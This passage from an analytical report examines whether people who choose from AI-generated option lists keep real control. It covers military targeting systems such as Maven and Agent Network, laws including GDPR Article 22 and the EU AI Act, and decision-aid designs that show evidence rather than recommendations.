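Unlike the coverage of a prediction set, the 97 per cent measures only the share of listed plans that would work. A program that listed one sound plan ten times would score 100 per cent. The brigade's software could offer ten workable ways to cross the bridge and omit a shallow ford two miles south without lowering its score.

A score for individual plans also doesn't show how good a list is. Suppose each plan's viability is independent of the others'. If a staff offers three plans, each with a 48 per cent chance of being viable, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one is viable. If a program offers ten plans at 97 per cent each, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one isn't. In both cases the commander needs someone who can tell which plans are viable.

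First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third experiment, told Henley that some of the machine's plans were "80% solutions" and a good foundation. She described building on them, not just choosing one. If she had only been able to select plan A, B or C, she could not have used what she knew to improve the other 20 per cent.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon's Agent Network has a wider job than the Nellis programs, which worked on problems that people gave them. The Department of War's June 2026 announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The contractors include Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Lumbra, a newer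 firm. The department states that the network doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that it "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision".

This is a promise about a new system. The announcement commits the department to testing and oversight but contains no test results. The seconds are the time the software needs to present options, and the announcement doesn't specify how long a commander will have to consider them.

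Because the software scans constantly, it helps frame decisions as well as generate options, since it influences which developments reach a commander. A commander could reject every option for attacking a missile launcher and still never hear about a convoy the agents passed over. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a defence intelligence official outside the programme was enthusiastic about agents but admitted that keeping track of how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge.

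### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is older, and more is known about it. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military intelligence, and Palantir now builds the main platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Maven puts data from many sources on one map, where image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target, compares the aircraft or weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike. An algorithm can propose and rank these options, so the user chooses from two machine-made lists, one of targets and one of ways to strike them.

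The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. It struck 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to US Central Command figures relayed by Vision of Humanity. In March, Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools were helping his forces sift data and decide faster. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes him as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and notes that he named no particular system. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that other senior officials named Maven and said the Pentagon relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

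Unnamed sources told The Washington Post that Maven, using Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before, but its description of the system relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents. None of these accounts shows how many of the targets Maven suggested and how many came from lists that planners had drawn up before the war. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how Maven had performed.

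The most serious allegation concerns a Tomahawk missile that hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war, killing at least 168 people according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators concluded that American forces were probably responsible. Military Times reports that the school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had stood inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by a congressional hearing in September, so an AI error remains a suspicion, and out-of-date records could have led to the strike without any AI.

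The school had its own website and was active on social media, so whoever approved the strike could in principle have learned what the building was from sources outside any targeting system. A finding about human control would need to establish whether anyone had the time, or a reason, to look.

### Do commanders still decide?

Ohlund makes the best case for offering more options. A bomber may have several ways to approach a target, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, jamming or other support. If software keeps all these plans ready, the commander can switch when the situation changes. A human staff with 19 minutes might produce only one usable plan, which would leave the commander with no alternative. Captain Dennis Williams of the Royal Canadian Air Force, another participant, hopes the time saved will let people concentrate on "the human aspects of warfare".

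Commanders would have more control if they did spend the time that way. But officials also want to use the time to act before the enemy does, and the same minutes can't be used for both.

At the September hearing of the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, witnesses argued that a person may formally approve a strike without controlling it. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International warned that speeding up the process makes it harder to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement. Both objections resemble Sharkey's demand that people have enough time to notice an illegitimate target.

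Holland Michel's report for the ICRC explains how this could happen even to conscientious officers. In the older process, one person might identify a vehicle, another estimate the harm to civilians, and a third choose a weapon, and each could catch the previous person's mistakes. If a single program does all of this and displays a finished proposal, the officer's only remaining decision is whether to trust the program. That decision gets harder with each step the program takes over, because the officer has to account for the uncertainty in every step at once. The Nellis programs performed one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model, and other software could eventually perform the rest.

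*Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports a related distinction made at a 2023 conference by Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales. In his view, when a machine only detects objects, people later in the process can catch its errors, but when it selects actions, there is far less human checking before an error takes effect. Checking can also decrease because fewer staff are needed. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 were doubtless moving data between incompatible systems, and the saving is impressive, but it also leaves far fewer people who might question why a school is on the target list.

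Having fewer planners also makes it harder for a commander to refuse the machine's options. The article on headquarters in War on the Rocks warns that a staff that stops practising may be unable to plan when its network fails. It would have the same problem if its commander rejected the machine's list. Like the shop owner with her standing order, a commander gets less from the right to refuse when the fallback is poor. If a commander's staff needs 19 minutes to produce its own plan and half of its plans don't work, she will accept a mediocre option from the machine.

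Several options may still be better than one. At the same conference, Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies military human-machine teams, argued that users can take a more critical view when a system sets out the pros and cons of each action than when it shows only the top-scoring one. He acknowledged that people need time to read these explanations, so they have to be brief.

How much time people had for each decision in Iran is unknown. The War on the Rocks article on oversight divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. But this would be the time per target only if one team made every decision, one after another, on the day of the strikes. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each target, and planners may have studied some targets for months. The time could also have varied widely, with a few decisions taking hours and many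 taking seconds.

The ICRC accepts that these systems could protect civilians by bringing more information together. But it worries that faster targeting works against "tactical patience", or slowing down, which is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. The commission opened its hearing with an example from Kirkuk in 2004, when an American squad leader met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He looked one of them in the eye, saw panic, and told his soldiers not to shoot the men, who were celebrating their brother's wedding.

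Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned the commission against blaming AI for everything, since it can check intelligence and detect changes in images, possibly including a new wall between a base and a school. He also said that people set the rules beforehand. If commanders decide that a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, a machine that stays within it is following their decision. This is Wood's thermostat argument again, and it is right about who sets the limit. But a limit on expected civilian deaths doesn't protect a school that the program has wrongly classified as part of a naval base.

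### Which facts would show control?

Records of what people do with the lists would be better evidence than either side's assurances. An obvious measure is the *rejection rate*, the share of recommendations that people turn down, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they catch. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and 30 are mistakes. One staff studies them and rejects 30, including 24 of the mistakes. Another is short of time, rejects 30 roughly at random and catches one mistake. Both reject 3 per cent, although the first lets six mistakes through and the second 29. Investigators would also need to establish which recommendations were wrong to tell the two staffs apart.

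*Time per decision* would help if it ran from when a person first sees the options to when they approve one, and if it were reported with the number of people involved and the shortest times as well as the average. Approval within four seconds is good evidence that someone didn't think carefully, although taking a long time doesn't prove that they did.

*Alterations* may be the most informative. An officer who moves a strike to the evening because a market closes at six has understood the plan well enough to improve it. If she sends a plan back with that reason and the program returns a different list, she and the program together are tracking a reason that matters. Records would have to separate these changes from trivial ones, such as renaming a file.

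Little of this appears in the official accounts. The Air Force has published how quickly people and programs produced plans in the Nellis trials and how many of those plans were viable. Its researchers collected data on the operators' performance and workload in the second trial, but Henley doesn't report how often operators changed or rejected a plan. The announcement of Agent Network gives none of these figures. For Iran, the public has the number of targets and Cooper's assurance.

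It isn't clear whether the Pentagon is gathering the data itself. Feldstein asked the commission how much the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. In May 2026 the department's inspector general found that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended and that a senior committee on the subject had stopped meeting. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties disclose any involvement of AI, which current law doesn't specifically require.

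Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that it can be difficult to reconstruct why a complex AI system made a particular recommendation. This is a serious obstacle to finding out why a target was on the list, but much less of one to finding out what officers did with the list, since a computer can log when an officer opened a plan, what she changed and when she approved it, even if nobody understands the model. The armed forces have reasons to keep such logs secret, because an enemy could learn from them how quickly commanders react. But they could show the logs to congressional committees in closed session, or publish how often officers reject or change the machine's suggestions without giving details of any target.

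## What do laws and official rules require of a person who picks from a list?

Some laws and official policies require a person to take part in a decision, and describe that part with phrases such as "meaningful human involvement" or "appropriate levels of human judgment". The main texts on automated decisions don't mention lists of options, so readers must infer from the wording how they apply to someone who picks from a list. Rules that require an organisation to publish how often people reject or change a machine's options are rarer.

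Suppose a man who can no longer climb his stairs asks his council for help. A program reads his file and offers an official three options: a handrail, a weekly visit from a carer, or a place on the waiting list for a ground-floor flat. It ruled out a stairlift because an old record lists the staircase as too narrow. The official has measured the staircase and knows that a lift would fit, but she has to pick one of the program's three options.

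The texts that might apply to her, or to an officer choosing among targets, differ in legal force.

| Text | What it covers | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Important decisions that a machine makes alone | EU law since 2018 |
| Guidelines on Article 22 | The same decisions | Guidance from EU data regulators |
| SCHUFA ruling | Scores on which others rely heavily | Binding interpretation of Article 22 |
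| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Much the same decisions as Article 22 | UK law, with these provisions in force since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk AI | EU law, but it applies to benefits software only from December 2027 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons with autonomous functions | US military policy |
| UN text on autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves | Draft with no agreed legal status |

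### When does a machine decide "solely"?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person explicitly consents. If a council official picks from a program's list of options, and the choice determines whether a man can reach his own bedroom, the effect is surely significant. But the council could argue that the decision isn't based "solely" on automated processing, because the official picks the outcome.

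The EU's data protection regulators said in their 2018 guidelines that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". Someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision" has to oversee it, and should consider all the relevant data. This is guidance, so a court could take a different view.

Whether the official meets this standard depends on how "the decision" is defined. She has full authority to change the decision if it means which of the three kinds of help the man gets, but if it means what help he gets, she can't change it to the one she thinks he needs. The guidelines don't settle which reading is right, probably because their drafters had in mind a reviewer looking at a single proposed result. But under the guidelines she should consider all the relevant data, and considering the width of the staircase achieves little if she can't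 act on it. The second reading therefore seems to fit their purpose better.

Courts have been willing to check whether a person with a formal role in a decision took a real part in it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to shut several drivers out of its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. The stairlift case is harder, because the official may think carefully about the three outcomes she can choose from.

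The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), also decided in 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. An applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA about the score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On the facts before the court, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The court reasoned that otherwise the agency, which could explain the score, would owe applicants no protection under Article 22, while the lender would owe them an explanation that it couldn't give.

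By analogy, compiling the list could be an automated decision to deny the man a stairlift. The official relies on the list even more than the lender relied on the score, because the program gives her no alternative. This is probably the best argument that a forced choice falls under Article 22, but the analogy is imperfect. A low score pushed lenders towards a single result, whereas the official still chooses among three quite different kinds of help. The gap that worried the court is also narrower if the council runs the program itself, since the man can put his questions to the council.

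Who excluded the stairlift also matters. Here the law permits a stairlift, but the program removed it because of a mistake in one man's file. If an act of parliament allowed councils to provide only handrails, carers and flats, the legislature would have limited the official's choice, and the program would just be applying the law.

Even if Article 22 applies, the council could still use the program under a law that authorises automated decisions and protects the applicant's interests. According to the regulation's preamble, these protections should include human intervention and a chance to challenge the result. A second official with the same three buttons could hardly provide either, because she couldn't correct the mistake.

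The man would also have a right to information about the program's logic. A 2025 case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), concerned an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract costing ten euros a month. The Court of Justice held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the system actually applied to their data. It suggested that an organisation might explain how different data would have changed the result. The man might then learn that a wider staircase would have put a stairlift on the list. Although the official already knew the record was wrong and could do nothing about it, the man could measure the stairs and prove the error.

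### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. Under the new wording, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. EU guidance also uses the word "meaningful", but the EU's Article 22 does not.

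The Act doesn't define the word. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. The council's program evaluates the man's health and housing, so this factor counts against the council. But the Act doesn't set the factor's weight, or require anyone to consider whether the person involved could have chosen an outcome that the machine left out. Ministers can make regulations describing cases that do or don't involve a person meaningfully, so they could settle the question for lists without a new act.

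The Act allows organisations to automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But if a decision uses sensitive information, such as health records, an organisation normally can't automate it unless the person explicitly consents, or unless a contract or a law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. The man's file is full of health information, so the council would much rather show that its official was meaningfully involved than have to meet these stricter conditions.

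The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives more detail in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which it wrote under the earlier law. It says reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it up, interpret it and consider additional factors. The official can reject any one of the program's three recommendations, but not all three. She can think about the width of the staircase but can't base her decision on it. A council that followed the spirit of this guidance would let her enter the stairlift as an option, but the guidance doesn't expressly require a way to add options.

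US policies that depend on the word "solely" have the same difficulty. The Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from relying solely on AI outputs to deny government benefits, as MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports. If an official had to choose among three machine-made outcomes, the department could argue that the official had made the decision. It might not need that argument, because a recent revision lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, including its bans on certain uses, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy.

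### A right to disregard the output

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an open choice. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

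The council's program would probably count as high-risk, because the Act lists software that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that only do preparatory work, but it never exempts systems that profile people. A supplier therefore shouldn't be able to get the exemption by claiming that drawing up a list is preparatory.

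If the output is the list, the official must be able to set aside the whole list. Choosing the handrail instead of the carer doesn't do that, because both are on the list. On this reading, a forced choice breaches Article 14. The supplier could reply that each of the three options is a separate output, so the official disregards two whenever she picks one. But she must also be able to decide not to use the system, and this program doesn't let her. The supplier's better defence is that the Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances. The supplier would then have to explain why it is proportionate to stop a trained official from correcting an obvious error.

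Article 14 still doesn't require the program to accept a fourth option. The council could comply by letting the official close the program and fill in a paper form. But if the form takes four months and needs a director's signature, her right to disregard the list is of little use. The council's own rules would also have to authorize her to award a stairlift, because the software can't give her that authority.

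The Act requires the system's design to help overseers stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a risk the Act calls automation bias. That awareness might make the official more suspicious of the handrail at the top of her list, but if she hadn't visited the house, she wouldn't learn from it that a stairlift had been a candidate.

Nobody can enforce this against the council yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

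### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

In the military version of the council official's case, an officer must attack one of three targets on a screen. US policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

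According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The vagueness is partly deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. It added that human judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon and can cover broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

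Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may identify possible targets and draw the operator's attention to them, provided the operator keeps control over the selection. An officer who picks one target out of three has selected it in the ordinary sense, but the definition doesn't specify whether the officer must also be able to reject all three or name another. Since the "appropriate" level of judgment depends on the situation, someone could argue that a forced choice leaves enough judgment when the options are three incoming missiles but not when they are three houses.

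Much of the software that draws up lists may fall outside the directive because it isn't part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Under the present definition, a planning program is separate from a missile if a person copies the target from the program into the missile's guidance system, even though the program may have shaped the attack more than the missile did.

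The rules may be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by the president on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It called for AI systems that respect the chain of command, which concerns who gives orders more than what options those people have. Nearly two weeks after the deadline, Military Times still described the 2023 version as the rule.

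The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require systems to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an operation, and keep records of target selection data and logic. If the power to end an operation applied while the officer was choosing, the officer could refuse all three targets. Investigators might be able to learn from the records what the software had discarded and why, which is more than any of the civilian rules clearly guarantee. But the draft, as the Arms Control Association describes it, doesn't give the officer a right to add a target, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

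Military doctrine may instead be moving toward less human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The guidance envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor, where people now initiate them, and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both could be true, because the guidance is about the future and the official was describing the present.

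### The UN talks

The international talks concern autonomous weapons. A machine that lists targets for a person isn't one, because the person does the selecting. Even a very strict treaty might therefore not cover such lists, and it might encourage manufacturers to add a selection screen to a weapon to avoid its rules.

The *Rolling Text* of December 2025 is a draft negotiated by the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW GGE on LAWS). It treats "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary, but the negotiators have disagreed about when a person must exercise it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether a person could do so indirectly, before the system selects a target. If so, whoever programmed the limits behind a target list could supply the required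 control, as in Wood's thermostat argument, even if the officer at the screen had very little.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a review conference in Geneva in November gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding instrument, which 163 of them had supported in a General Assembly committee the month before. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and the United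 States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the existing law of armed conflict still applies. That law may be more useful than the new drafts for judging target lists. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one. An attacker forced to choose among three unlawful targets could not obey this rule.

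The same article requires an attacker who can choose among several military targets offering a similar advantage to select the one whose attack would probably endanger civilians least. The rule applies when a choice "is possible" and has no stated requirement that the targets be on a list. If a radar station in the desert would serve as well as the three beside a town, the duty plausibly extends to the desert station even if the software left it out. An officer who didn't know about the station may not be at fault, but the commanders who chose the software might be. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, so the rule doesn't bind it as a treaty obligation.

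### Do oversight rules make bad systems respectable?

Most of these rules assume that a suitably empowered person will catch the machine's mistakes. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they restricted solely automated decisions, required people to keep some discretion, or asked for meaningful human input. He argued from the evidence that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies demand, so the policies give a false sense of security. He also argued that they legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms and let agencies and suppliers pass responsibility to the officials who use them.

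The council could truthfully tell the man that an official had considered his case and chosen a handrail. He would probably assume she could have chosen a stairlift, and any complaint he made would be about her. Greater freedom wouldn't entirely answer Green's objection, since people often accept poor suggestions they could have refused. In Poland, a program put unemployed people into categories that determined what help they might get. Employment clerks could change the category, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. The figure doesn't show how many of the categories were wrong, but it is hard to believe that so few needed changing.

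Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the rules create enforceable duties. The Uber drivers won because the law distinguished real human involvement from symbolic involvement. Under the GDPR, a company that breaches Article 22 risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although each EU country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. Without any such rule, the council could dismiss the official and let the program award handrails without anyone involved having measured the staircase.

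This reply is strongest where an outsider can complain and get the records needed to prove the complaint. It is much weaker for Directive 3000.09, which binds the Pentagon's own staff and gives no remedy to a family living beside a target. It is also weak where the duty is so vague that offering a person three options might satisfy it.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. Before using the system on any applicant, the council would have to test whether its officials notice when a suitable outcome is missing from the list, and what they can do about it. Applicants could still have a right to challenge decisions afterwards, but the man wouldn't have to discover, from a list he may never see, that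 a stairlift had been an option.

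## How can a list be designed and tested so that the choice carries more control?

The council could add a "none of these" button to the official's screen, but the button would give her little control if it only opened the paper form that takes four months.

### A refusal that leads somewhere

Refusing a list is useful only if the next step is almost as easy as accepting. The official might press the button, type "stairlift", enter the width she measured and get a supervisor's answer within two days. The care home's manager can't wait two days, so she needs a fallback in place before the leak, such as a rehearsed plan for shutting the windows and keeping everyone indoors. A better fallback lets her turn down more of the program's options, as with the shop owner's standing order.

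If the form requires the official to write a reason when she refuses a list but not when she accepts one, refusing takes more effort. The council could ask for a one-line reason in both cases, though that would slow every decision.

The main drawback of letting people choose something that isn't on the list is that they also do so when the list is good, as they seem to have done in the photograph experiment. The option is most useful where a missing choice could do serious harm or where the person often knows things the program doesn't, and it is of little use in tasks like labelling blurred pictures of chairs.

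### Changing the limits and asking again

A refusal gives the program no information about what was wrong with the list. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) presents a tool that lets people change what they are asking for. In its example, two trucks with three units of fuel each have to deliver packages, and no plan can meet every goal the user might have. The user chooses which goals the plan must meet, looks at the result, changes the goals and generates another plan. She can also ask why a plan doesn't meet a particular goal. If she asks why the blue truck doesn't visit the café, she learns that a visit would mean either leaving package 3 undelivered or carrying packages 2 and 3 in different trucks.

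The tool gets these answers by finding minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that no plan can meet together, though some plan can meet the rest if the user drops any one. Suppose the care home's manager wants everyone out within 45 minutes, nobody separated from a carer, and no vehicles on the bridge. Across her eight plans there are two minimal conflicts: the time limit clashes with keeping people together and also with avoiding the bridge. Dropping the time limit resolves both and gives her the 47-minute plan on the river road. If she keeps it, she has to give up both other goals. A list of three plans would show her this trade-off less clearly.

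*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the user type such questions in ordinary language. A language model translates the question into a formal one, conventional software works out the answer, and a language model puts the answer into words. In a pilot study, however, people without training often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range of them, so Fouilhé and colleagues had the system suggest some. That probably helps, but the suggestions are another machine-made list, and a user may never ask about something that isn't on it.

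The evidence for this design is still limited. Eifler and Hoffmann tried their tool on six planning researchers who already knew the theory behind it, and they describe the encouraging outcome as preliminary. They also assigned points to each goal to give the testers something to aim for. They admit that this contradicts the tool's purpose, which is to help people whose preferences are hard to put into numbers.

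Their tool also limits control because users can change the goals but not the starting facts or the available actions. With a tool like this, the official could find out that the stairlift failed because of the recorded width of the staircase, but she couldn't correct the width. The manager couldn't add "stay indoors" as an action. Letting people edit the facts would solve the official's problem, but people can also alter facts to get the result they want, as some of the bank's loan officers did. The council would therefore need a record of who changed what.

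### Different kinds of option, and the ones left out

Distance rules and similar methods can keep near-duplicates off a list, but someone has to decide which differences count. A designer could give several managers twenty old evacuation plans and ask them to group the ones they consider the same. If the managers group them by road, the program should offer one plan for each road. If they group them by which residents lose their carers, the program needs a different measure of similarity. On a short list, showing the fastest plan for each road leaves no room for the 42-minute compromise. It is also uncertain whether people choose better from a varied list, since the experiment with storm routes didn't test this.

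Even a varied list can hide a mistake in the filter, and showing some of the rejected options greyed out can help people catch it. Nobody could read thousands of rejected landing sites, so the most useful ones to show are those that broke only one rule and would otherwise have ranked near the top. The official's screen might add a grey line to her three options, reading "Stairlift: would rank first, but the stairs are 66 cm wide and the minimum is 70."

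These extra lines take up space and attention, and they may tempt people to override a limit that exists for a good reason. A targeting program could show that it had removed a hospital from the list without offering a button to put it back. The display also can't show options the program never generated, such as staying indoors during the leak.

### Answering before seeing the list

People who write down their own answer before seeing the machine's have at least looked for one. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, discusses experiments on this and related methods, which psychologists call *cognitive forcing*. The methods made people slightly less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but they didn't significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked these designs least. They can also make people too attached to their own answers. Le, Miller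 and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite studies in which radiologists who answered first used a machine's advice less, even though the machine was more accurate. In the dermatology study, some doctors who answered first still gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

In *Clinician input steers AI*, the chatbot is instructed to ask the doctor whether she wants to upload her own assessment before it begins an analysis described in its instructions as "independent". If she uploads her assessment, the analysis is no longer independent. A safer program would store her assessment where the option generator can't read it and reveal it only after the list is complete.

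It could then add her answer to the list as another row, with the same calculations beside it. This might have helped the pilots who examined their own western route more harshly than the computer's eastern one, because they would have seen both routes' exposure to the storms and turbulence in the same format. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, instead have the AI build on the person's reasoning. Such a system has to read that reasoning, so it can't also check it independently.

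### Evidence instead of recommendations

Miller objects that cognitive forcing only delays the machine's opinion. He asks the reader to imagine two friends. Bluster always announces what he thinks is the right decision and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller wants decision aids to be more like Prudence, and calls this approach *evaluative AI*. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. But the preference for Prudence may be weaker at the end of a long shift than in a lecture.

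In his example, a program helps a doctor identify a skin lesion from seven possible diagnoses. It highlights three likely ones but doesn't recommend any. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma and sees that the lesion's position on the back, its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then check the other diagnoses the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for images, demonstrated on skin cancers.

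The evidence against a diagnosis may be more valuable than the evidence for it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the most successful quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence that it was wrong. Those who fixated on one idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better.

Le and colleagues calculated such evidence with a measure called the *weight of evidence*:

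weight of *x* for *h* = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

Here P(*x* | *h*) is the probability of seeing feature *x* if hypothesis *h* is true, and P(*x* | not *h*) is the probability of seeing it if *h* is false. Suppose 40 per cent of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 10 per cent of other lesions. The ratio is 4, so bleeding has a weight of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, and supports the diagnosis. If 10 per cent of these carcinomas itch, compared with 30 per cent of other lesions, itching has a weight of −1.10 and counts against it. If the two features are independent, the weights for a lesion that both bleeds and itches add up to 0.29, which raises the odds of carcinoma by a third. A doctor who first put the chance of carcinoma at one in five would then put it at one in four. Le and colleagues' model also lets a person adjust how much each feature counts, so a dermatologist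 could set the weight of an irrelevant feature, such as dense hair, to zero.

The researchers tested the approach on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the program's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the program was wrong about half of them.

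| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the program when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

People who saw evidence on all three prices had the best Brier score, which penalises people for being confident and wrong, and they took no longer than the others. They agreed with the program's mistakes much less often, but they also missed more of its correct answers.

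Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the program is right. Compared with the group that saw predictions, the group with evidence on all three prices did at most 20.6 percentage points better when the program was wrong and 6.6 points worse when it was right. If those differences stayed the same for a better program, showing the prediction would produce more right answers once the program was right more than about 76 per cent of the time. A test in which the program fails half the time therefore favours hiding its predictions.

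Evidence can also mislead. For one house, the program showed only positive evidence for "medium" and strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the right answer was high. The program had selected and weighed the evidence, so people who followed it repeated the program's mistake even though they were judging for themselves.

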